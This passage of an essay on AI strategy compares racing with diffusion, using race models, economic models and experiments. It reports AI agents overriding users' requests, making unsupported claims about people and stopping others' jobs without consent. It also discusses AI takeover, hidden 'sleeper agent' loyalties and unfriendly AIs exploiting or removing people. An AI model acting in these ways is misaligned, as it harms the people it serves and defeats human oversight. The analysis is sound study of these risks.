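A balance among AIs therefore protects people only if the AIs are neither too bad nor too good at making agreements. AIs that cannot trust one another at all may fight, with people caught in between, but complete trust would stop them from restraining one another. The danger of collusion would be smaller if friendly AIs held a large share of the power, because a coalition without them would be weak.

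Friendly AIs might not keep a large share of the world's resources even if they start with one. AIs that spend resources on protecting people, or refuse to use harmful methods, may grow more slowly than those that do neither. If friendly AIs start with a tenth of the world's resources and grow by 5 per cent a year while the rest grow by 7, they will have less than 2 per cent after a century. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists "multipolar traps", in which everyone ends up worse off by acting in their own interest, among the main dangers of a many-AI world. Friendly AIs could respond by copying the methods of their fastest-growing rivals and postponing their spending on people. That works only if people can safely wait and the fastest methods are ones a friendly AI would be willing to use.

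### Rivalry for what people produce

*AI Rights for Human Safety* compares people and misaligned AIs to nations with incompatible goals, whose competition could end in violence. But such nations also trade, and an unfriendly AI might find people more useful alive than dead. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) builds a series of models of this possibility. He assumes that a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare but wants something people have, such as zinc.

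In the model with competition, each AI is strong enough to take whatever it likes from the people in its own area but cannot take anything from another AI. It can steal everything at once, in which case people move much of their production to a rival that takes less. Or it can skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets from stealing everything, s what it gets in each later period after people have fled, and T what it gets in each period from skimming. Let δ be the value it places on receiving something one period later, as a fraction of receiving it now. It should skim if

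δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything. With invented figures of 100 for S, 10 for s and 30 for T, the AI skims if δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a digital mind to be patient enough, since it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Thompson gets the same inequality for a single AI with no rivals. People can't leave for another AI, but they would produce less after losing everything, so a patient AI taxes them instead of robbing them. The argument is therefore a reason to expect better outcomes for people under an unfriendly single winner as well as in a world with many AIs. Competition helps people further only if a rival offers better terms, and Thompson notes that they lose this advantage if the AIs collude.

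Competition could even make the AIs less patient. Suppose an AI with a δ of 0.95 faces a 25 per cent chance in each period that a rival will destroy it. It then values the next period at only 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, times as much as the current one, and on the figures above it takes everything now. Thompson excludes this possibility by assuming that AIs cannot take from one another. Competition protects people only if the AIs are strong enough to offer a refuge and secure enough to plan ahead.

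Thompson also considers AIs that have only one chance to steal from people, which might happen if many of them had weak claims to the same people. People could then produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, and make more only for an AI that paid in advance. The idea comes from a study of how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

All of these models depend on people producing something that an AI wants. Thompson argues that they would, because a superintelligence would have better uses for its own time than making zinc. However, people also take up land and energy. If an AI could get more from covering a farm with solar panels than from anything the farmers produced, it would gain by removing them, even if it had better uses for its time than farming. Thompson suggests that people might pay an AI that needs nothing from them to limit the damage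 it does, but it is hard to see what they could pay it with.

The standard for success in these models is also low, since people survive but no one can punish or remove the AIs that live off them. If that were permanent, it would be a catastrophe under the definition used here, because people would have lost control of the future. The models support the claim that some catastrophes would be much less bad than extinction more strongly than the claim that people need no friendly AIs.

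### Experiments with groups of agents

All three rules treat friendliness as a property of each AI and assume that enough friendly AIs will produce a good result. Two sets of experiments from 2026 give some reason to doubt that assumption, even when each AI behaves acceptably on its own.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single AI agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one job, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and the cost limit.

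Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on one task, was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a team on another task.

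Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they did notice that it would harm patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents. They explained the results of the news task less well.

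Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change anyone's work. This is discouraging for a world with many AIs, where there may be nobody who can appoint such an agent. But Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models working for the same employer, and the programmers in the basic team could not talk to one another. No agent was trying to cause harm, so the experiment did not test whether good AIs can contain a bad one.

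In a many-AI world, different AIs would also serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this in 77 scenarios where several users had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In one arrangement, one agent, the coordinator, acted for all the users. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in three of the four settings, for two Claude models. For the clinic, it shows the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

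| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants had to arrange group meals and trips. The coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 per cent of the team runs, depending on the model. The Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs. Paliskara and colleagues do not show that either behaviour caused the teams' poor results.

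When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model. If friendly AIs behaved like this in an emergency, having more of them might not protect people much more.

The models also differed widely in how they treated one another. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. This is some evidence against the idea that all AIs will fail alike, at least in everyday conduct. But runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, which is a worrying sign for the hope that considerate AIs will prevail.

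Better instructions removed some of the gaps. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. Success with separate Opus 5 agents rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. A team leader helped the groups that shared a computing budget, but a leader that could only place the final order did little for the personal assistants. So separate agents need not do worse, but the remedies differed between settings, and the researchers could choose them only after seeing what had gone wrong.

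These results give only limited support to racing, because the coordinator was trying to serve every user and so corresponds to a single winner that is friendly. Its better performance suggests that a many-AI world is worth less than a world with a friendly single winner, which means M is below 1. But someone choosing between racing and diffusion has to compare the many-AI world with a single winner that may not be friendly. If p were 50 per cent, a coordinator that achieved 84 per cent when friendly and nothing otherwise would average 42 per cent. The separate agents in the clinic achieved 71 per cent before anyone improved their instructions, though the comparison favours them because none of them was trying to kill the patients.

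## How racing and sharing change the danger

Comparing one AI with ten at the same p leaves out how spreading AI affects the care people take in building it. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander objected to OpenAI's plan mainly because openness would let the most careless developer set the pace for everybody. In his example, the careful Dr. Good can beat the hasty Dr. Amoral only if Dr. Good has an advantage. Alexander had hoped the best researchers would provide one by recognizing the danger and joining Dr. Good. But if they work out how to build a superintelligence and publish the plans before they finish testing it, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them at once.

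Alexander compares spreading AI widely to the actions of a rich and influential group who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Their physicists invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, and the group sends the instructions to every household. But a bomb built slightly wrong destroys a hemisphere, and with so many builders, somebody is bound to make a mistake even if nobody is malicious.

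He accepts OpenAI's argument for sharing if AI is both easy to control and slow to improve. The main danger would then be a single owner with too much power, which sharing would help to prevent. But if AI improves very quickly, tests on a system as clever as a cow may reveal little about how it will behave once it is superhuman. And if control is hard, a superhuman system may resist correction. In either case, Dr. Good needs time for testing, which he loses by publishing.

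Alexander treats carefulness as a fixed trait, so Dr. Good stays careful however close Dr. Amoral gets. A real Dr. Good might start skipping tests if he saw he was about to lose. If so, racing, like sharing, can raise p.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race between developers who all know the danger. It works as follows:

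- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the level of enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, but think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

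The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 10, this rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any completely safe rival, however skilled.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capabilities. One example has two teams, with µ at 2 and e at 1.

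Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If both teams are completely safe, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 per cent of the time, but its AI would succeed in only 90 per cent of those cases, so its expected payoff would be about 0.49. So neither team cuts its precautions, and there is no risk of disaster.

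The general formula comes from balancing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss are equal when

s = µ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this comes to more than 1. If µ were 1 in the example, both teams would choose a safety level of 0.5, and there would be a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

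Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A strong team can afford precautions because it will probably win anyway, while a weak one has to gamble. The equilibrium safety level for a team with capability c is

s = c/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. In the example, this is half the team's capability. The more capable team always wins, and the average risk of disaster is 33 per cent.

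Finally, suppose every team knows every other team's capability. The leader then has to worry only about the team in second place, and chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is the gap between their capabilities. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, for instance, the leader's safety is 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so its expected payoff would be below 0.3. If it stays behind, it has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking. With e at 1, as in the main example, the average risk is 42 per cent.

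### More teams, more enmity and more information

The table applies the formulas to races with µ at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous because teams give up more safety to avoid losing to someone they dislike. The race is always at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, including their own, as when they have that knowledge. Once teams know their own capability, it is less clear whether learning about one another's makes the race safer. With two teams, enmity (e) at 0.5 and µ at only 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public.

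Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability. In that case, the weak teams take most of the risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra competition. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (µ) at 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. At that level of enmity, five teams are safer than two whenever µ is above about 3.8.

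This is a poor argument for diffusion, though, because publishing a model shows everybody roughly what its recipients can do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone who divided teams for this reason would have to keep them from learning one another's capabilities. If the five teams in the example did learn them, the risk would rise from 4 to 27 per cent.

Publishing also narrows the leader's advantage. Suppose capabilities are public, e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.6, so the risk is 40 per cent. Giving away half the lead cuts the gap to 0.3 and raises the risk to 70 per cent, and giving away all of it makes disaster certain. This supports Alexander's conclusion without assuming a Dr. Amoral, since every team in the model values safety equally.

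Sharing might also build trust. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that groups could reduce enmity by sharing technology or merging into joint projects. If the leader gave away half its lead and this lowered e from 1 to 0.4, its safety level would be 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the risk would fall from 40 to 25 per cent. But when the lead is halved, the risk falls only if enmity drops by more than half. Such a drop is easier to imagine between two laboratories that form a partnership than between a laboratory and thousands of strangers who download its work.

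In Armstrong's model, helping a team race can raise or lower the risk, depending on which team gets the help. If supporters help the leading team extend its lead from 0.6 to 0.9, the risk falls from 40 to 10 per cent, but if they help the second team close the gap to 0.1, it rises to 90 per cent. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that OpenAI raised the risk in this second way, because DeepMind's comfortable lead would have let it take time to check its work. Someone who backs a trailing project because it is more careful therefore has to show that its care outweighs the pressure it puts on the leader. The model can't settle that because its teams differ only in capability.

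The model also has each team choose its precautions only once. A commenter on the forum post *AI arms race* objects that a laboratory might invest far more in safety if its leaders came to believe their current work could destroy humanity. Learning about its own progress might therefore make a team more careful. The commenter thinks this weakens the finding about teams' knowledge of themselves and distinguishes it from the finding about their knowledge of rivals.

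In most of the more recent models, more competitors mean more danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When two laboratories race, each spends 11 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each spends 50 per cent, for which the model assumes a 75 per cent chance. With four or five, each spends 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81 per cent.

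Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win. According to the article, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, because they can spend more on both speed and precautions. Giving extra computing power to two established laboratories may therefore have a very different effect from dividing it among ten new ones.

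### Publishing everything at once

Sharing could slow the race if every laboratory published each discovery about capability immediately. In the same three-laboratory model, a laboratory that speeds up would then gain no lead, because the others would advance with it, but it would still face the extra danger. Each laboratory therefore slows to the pace they would choose jointly. Getting from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6 per cent.

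Alexander and Armstrong reach the opposite conclusion because their developers can still get ahead after the knowledge is public. Alexander's Dr. Amoral has the same plans as Dr. Good, but he gains time by not testing them. Two of Armstrong's teams with equal capability can each try to win by dropping precautions. In the publishing model, every laboratory uses a fixed share of its computing power for safety, so none can gain speed by using less. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a developer can still gain an advantage by being careless once everyone has the same discoveries. If the last step is to switch on a finished system and developers can do so without testing it, they keep that advantage even after the plans are published.

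*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also lists some ways real publishing falls short. A delay in publishing gives the publisher a head start, laboratories may keep some research private, and discoveries reach foreign rivals who may publish nothing in return. OpenAI's original plan was for one laboratory to publish, which would not have ended the contest even in the model.

### When a larger disaster doesn't deter

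One might expect people to slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. He imagines two states that could each deploy an advanced AI. The first to do so pays a cost, I. With probability q its AI is safe and worth V, of which the other state receives a share, S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state H. The state that deploys first expects

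(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)H − I,

and the other expects

SqV − (1 − q)H.

The cost of catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a state compares going first with going second. If the second state's share is less than half, each state prefers to go first when

V > I/[q(1 − 2S)].

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, q is 50 per cent, H is 1,000 and the second state gets nothing. The first state then expects −460 and the second −500. Both would be much better off if nobody deployed, but each would still prefer being first to being second, by a margin of 40. If H rises to 10,000, the first state expects −4,960 and the second −5,000, so the margin is still 40.

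Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which states deploy despite expecting a loss. In the example, a state wants to go first if V is above 20 but expects to profit only if V is above 1,020. Raising H to 10,000 lifts the second threshold to 10,020 and leaves the first at 20, so a worse disaster widens the region. Tan also expects the race to continue after a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", because the prize for winning would be as large as before.

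The result depends on the assumption that waiting protects nobody. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. It therefore compares a first strike with peace, so the harm from a nuclear war does not cancel out of the comparison. With the same figures, a first strike would make sense only if V were above 1,020.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out of the condition for going first, but its probability remains, through the chance of success, q. If V is 100 and I is 10, each state prefers to go second once q is below 10 per cent. Tan's states would therefore stop if catastrophe were almost certain, but a tenfold increase in its severity would not change their choice.

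Fear can speed up the race if each state thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose a state gives itself a 60 per cent chance of success and its rival 50 per cent. If H is 1,000, going first has an extra benefit of 1,000 × 0.1, or 100, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If H is 10,000, the premium is 1,000. People who want to race because they think their chosen project is the most careful are making this argument. It may be sound if they are right about the difference, but their rivals may believe the same about themselves. If both sides hurry, both have less time for safety research, and the chance of success falls whoever wins.

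### When a higher risk does

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that fear of a disaster can lead firms to hold back. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed, g, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability increases, where α is larger than β.

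The firms can race, or they can advance together at the speed of safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each unit of capability increases their profits at a rate of α − β. But a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up the full α. The outcome depends on how these gains compare with the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike when firms race:

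- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worth more to both firms than pacing, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can last. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but all-out racing cannot, because a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival continues to race.

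When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raises g to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms gain less by getting ahead of it.

A leading firm can benefit from slowing down even if its rival does not, because the danger depends on the most advanced AI. By staying at the safe level, the leader removes the danger until its rival catches up. A firm in second place cannot remove the danger by slowing down, and even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, it races until it catches up.

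Fudenberg and Koh's disagreement with Tan is mainly about what a developer achieves by holding back. In Tan's model, a state cannot prevent the catastrophe by waiting, because its rival deploys at the same risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that holds back makes both firms safe for a time, and the other firm can see this and respond. Falling behind is also less harmful in their model, because the follower still earns profits and can catch up, whereas Tan expects the second state to get almost nothing. Finally, Tan increases the size of the loss, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its probability, which discourages deployment in Tan's model too.

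Each model may be right about a different stage of the race. While the leader is well ahead and danger builds gradually, the leader can reduce the risk by slowing down, as Fudenberg and Koh assume. When either side could deploy within days and the winner would gain a decisive advantage, Tan's model fits better. Tan thinks reliable monitoring could calm the early race by showing the leader that its rival is far behind. Near the end, he expects the same information to provoke a lagging state into deploying an unsafe AI before its rival finishes.

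This is a problem for supporters of racing. If the first AI will settle everything, as they believe, the last stage of the race will be the kind in which fear is least likely to make anyone more careful. They could avoid this only if their project were so far ahead that nobody could challenge it.

### What developers need to know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes it more dangerous. A firm that can develop a model in secret for some time can abandon pacing and build a lead before its rival reacts. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the rival would find out soon enough.

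*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a similar race in which a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If they find out slowly, both may keep going until disaster is certain, because neither expects its own stop to be noticed in time. Both also race to disaster when each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

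These findings are compatible with Armstrong's because the teams in his model cannot react to one another. They learn only how close the race is, and a close race makes them cut corners. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see a rival hold back and respond by holding back too. Evidence that a rival has slowed down is therefore more useful than evidence that the race is close. But a partial improvement in monitoring can backfire when the firms trust each other only moderately. A firm that expects to learn fairly soon that its rival has stopped may keep going and wait for the rival to stop first. If detection becomes fast enough, both firms can again be willing to stop early.

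Diffusion makes this mutual restraint harder because each developer has more rivals to watch and trust. If each developer independently had a 99 per cent chance of answering restraint with restraint, two developers would both do so 98 per cent of the time, but a hundred would all do so only 37 per cent of the time. A single developer that doesn't show restraint may restart the race if it has the computing power to compete.

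### Sharing the gains

Giving others the capability helps them finish first, whereas promising them a share of the gains makes finishing first less important. OpenAI's founders moved towards sharing the gains when they decided that everyone should benefit from AI but that they did not have to share the science.

In Tan's model, the larger the second state's share, the more valuable an AI must be before the states rush to deploy it. With I at 10 and q at 50 per cent, they rush when V is above 20 if the second state gets nothing. The threshold rises to 40 if it gets a quarter, 100 if it gets 40 per cent and 200 if it gets 45 per cent. If it gets half, going first is not better at any value of V, because the second state receives just as much without bearing the cost.

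Tan also calculates the share that would make the states wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together, counting the harm to both. It is

S = (1 − q)H/[I + 2(1 − q)H].

With H at 1,000, this comes to 500/1,010, or 49.5 per cent. The share approaches one half as the possible catastrophe gets worse, so promising a modest share would do little in the races where the catastrophe could be worst. But if the states share almost equally, each may wait for the other to pay for an AI that is already safe. Tan thinks too much delay is better than too little, because people can recover from a delay.

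A winner could also give some of its profits to good causes instead of to its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a pledge to the Armstrong model. Because the winner keeps less, the losers have less to resent, which has the same effect as lowering e. Take two firms that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 2 and e at 0.5. Without a pledge, the risk of disaster is 23 per cent. Suppose each firm promises to give away half its winnings and values donated money 80 per cent as much as money it keeps. Their effective enmity then falls to 0.28 and the risk to 13 per cent. If they promise all their winnings, both fall to zero.

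The firms may gain from such a promise. Without it, each expects a payoff of about 0.58, after allowing for the chances of losing and of disaster. If both promise everything, each expects 0.8. Joining would be worthwhile even for a firm that valued money it donated at only about 60 per cent of money it kept. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join as the race becomes more dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave after learning who is ahead. In their version, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so no firm is bound by it alone.

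The main weakness of promises to share is that they are hard to enforce. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with enormous profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A single winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay, and rivals who foresee this will race as hard as before. Promises to share are therefore most needed when one winner takes everything, but they are also least believable then.

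A project that could prove its AI would be friendly might not need such a promise. Its rivals would benefit from the AI too, so they would lose little if it won, and e would be close to zero. Rivals have much more to fear from an AI that obeys someone else. A project's intention to benefit everyone can make the race safer only if its competitors believe in it.

These effects can change the choice between racing and diffusion. Suppose two teams are racing with public capabilities, µ at 2 and e at 0.5. The risk is 23 per cent, so racing is worth 0.77. Diffusion raises the number of teams to five and the risk from the first AI to 45 per cent. If there is still an even chance that the first AI dominates, diffusion is worth 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × M, and M must be about 0.99 for diffusion to match racing. If the two teams also agreed to the pledge of half their winnings, racing would be worth 0.87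 and M would have to be about 1.19, so diffusion could match racing only for someone who preferred a many-AI world to a friendly single winner. But if diffusion were sure to prevent any AI from dominating, it would beat racing whenever M was above 0.77, or above 0.87 with the pledge.

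## What each outcome is worth, and to whom

In the last example, racing was worth 0.87 because it carried a 13 per cent risk of disaster and every other result counted as a complete success. The threshold rule also treats any first AI that avoids catastrophe as a complete success. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on existential risk would make sense if all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. But an obedient AI controlled by a company or a government could lead to many futures in between.

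Supporters of racing also tend to assume that a world with mostly unfriendly AIs would be nearly worthless. If friendly AIs held a tenth of the world's resources, some people would consider that almost as good as friendly AIs holding all of them, while others would consider it only a tenth as good. This disagreement is about ethics, so forecasting the chance that the first advanced AI is catastrophic can't settle it.

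### A winner that only obeys its owner

Let W be the average value of a first AI that is not catastrophic, on the scale where a friendly single winner is worth 1. Racing then has an expected value of

(1 − p)W,

and diffusion is better when

p > 1 − D/W.

The table gives the threshold for the four values of D used earlier.

| Value of diffusion (D) | W = 1 | W = 0.8 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 94% | 90% |
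| 0.3 | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 25% | Diffusion at any p |
| 0.9 | 10% | Diffusion at any p | Diffusion at any p |

Someone with a D of 0.3 who expects a winner worth only half as much as a friendly one should switch to diffusion when the chance of catastrophe reaches 40 per cent, instead of 70. Someone with a D of 0.6 and the same expectation should choose diffusion even if she is sure that the first AI will not be catastrophic. The threshold for the person in the first row hardly changes, because half of a good future is still worth ten times what she expects from diffusion.

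W can be an average of very different outcomes. The person from the opening section put p at 1 per cent but saw a 40 per cent chance that the owners of a winning, obedient AI would use it to rule everyone else. Suppose she values their rule at 0.1 and thinks they would otherwise use the AI for everyone's good. W is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.64, and racing is worth about 0.63. She would therefore prefer diffusion if D were above about 0.63, whereas she would have needed a D above 0.99 if she had counted every outcome short of catastrophe as friendly.

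These figures hold D fixed, but a fear of rulers can also lower D, because diffusion may still end with one dominant holder. That person may be a tyrant too, and nobody will have chosen them for their character.

People will also disagree about W depending on whose AI it is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests instead of humanity's. A president might value an AI that obeys him at 1 and one that obeys his rival at 0.2. If he believed the rival would otherwise win with no risk of catastrophe, he would race at any p below 80 per cent. Someone in a third country who valued either victory at 0.5 would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe to change which of them won.

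In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who thought this way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of it. They would impose most of that risk on people who do not share their view of the rival.

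### Ruling without supporters

Dictators today need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders and workers to keep the economy running, and all of these people can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would make refusal ineffective, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal to him alone.

A head of state can seize power with the help of AI even if nobody plotted it from the start. In one scenario, military officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority. As a result, in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order that helps him seize power.

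The head of an AI company could act more secretly. If AIs had replaced his staff, he could tell them to make the next generation of systems loyal to him while appearing to serve everyone. Those systems would help design later ones, some of which would eventually run military robots. No other human would need to know. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models with hidden aims that they act on only when they get the chance. Inspectors might struggle to find a hidden loyalty in a system much more advanced than their own.

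A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and use it to design weapons, break into military computers or plan a political takeover. It would not have to defeat the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

A ruler who took power this way could later replace even his closest allies with AIs, and strikes would no longer threaten him. Forethought warns that he might stay in power indefinitely by having AIs preserve and pursue his goals. If his country had a large enough lead in AI, he could extend his rule to the rest of the world. Such rule does not count towards p, but it could be as permanent as a catastrophe.

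The danger is greatest for the kind of racing that its supporters most hope will work. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if a single project has the most advanced AI, although company leaders or officials could still attempt one if several projects were equally capable. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that concentrating ultimate power in one organisation would intensify the contest to lead it and favour people ruthless enough to win, which is a reason to expect the odds of a coup to rise with the power at stake. Even if supporters are right to trust a project's present leaders, more ruthless people may therefore replace them.

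Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want a democracy to race so that a dictatorship cannot win. Rendall and colleagues agree that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, but point out that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside the United States. The case for the democracy may survive this objection. Suppose that lasting tyranny is worth 0.1, and that its chance is 20 per cent if the democracy wins and 90 per cent if its rival does. Then W is 0.82 for the democracy and 0.19 for the rival. This gap is a strong reason to prefer the democracy, but its victory is still worth less than the 1 that the usual threshold requires.

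### Whether a bad ruler is better than a catastrophe

A supporter of racing can reply that even a flawed human ruler is far better than extinction. Most rulers would want some people alive, and a selfish one could make billions of people rich while giving up little himself. If nearly every catastrophe would mean extinction, this is a good reason to keep W well above zero. The argument would not apply to a ruler who enjoyed cruelty, whose rule might be worse than extinction.

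The reply is weaker if AI takes control but leaves people alive. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a human who seized power would be worse than an AI that did. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel, whereas developers try to reward AIs only for good behaviour and can monitor them much more closely. The humans most likely to seize power may also be unusually narcissistic and callous, and they may want revenge, which an AI with strange aims would have less reason to seek.

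Davidson is comparing rulers who actually took over. This also counts against the AI, because its takeover would suggest that its training had failed. He thinks the failure might be partial, since developers might give an AI decent values but fail to stop it from seeking power to pursue them. But he also expects future AIs to learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity more than kindness, and such an AI might waste much of the future. In the experiment on an OpenAI model, the model became more willing to break a promise as its training went on, which adds to this worry. A human ruler might behave better once he was secure and had nothing left to gain from mistreating people.

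A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalls that several people in that community had already discussed the question and, unlike Davidson, concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average than an AI takeover.

The two halves of Davidson's argument push the threshold in opposite directions. Let b be the average value of a catastrophe, which has been 0 until now. Racing is worth (1 − p)W + pb, and if b is below D and D is below W, diffusion is better when

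p > (W − D)/(W − b).

Someone with a W of 0.5, a D of 0.3 and a b of 0 has a threshold of 40 per cent. If she raises b to 0.1 because some AI rulers would be tolerable, her threshold rises to 50 per cent, since racing has become less dangerous. If she also lowers W to 0.35 because human rulers would be worse than she thought, it falls to 20 per cent. If she came to think that human and AI rulers were equally bad, p would not matter, and she would only have to ask whether diffusion was better than being ruled by either.

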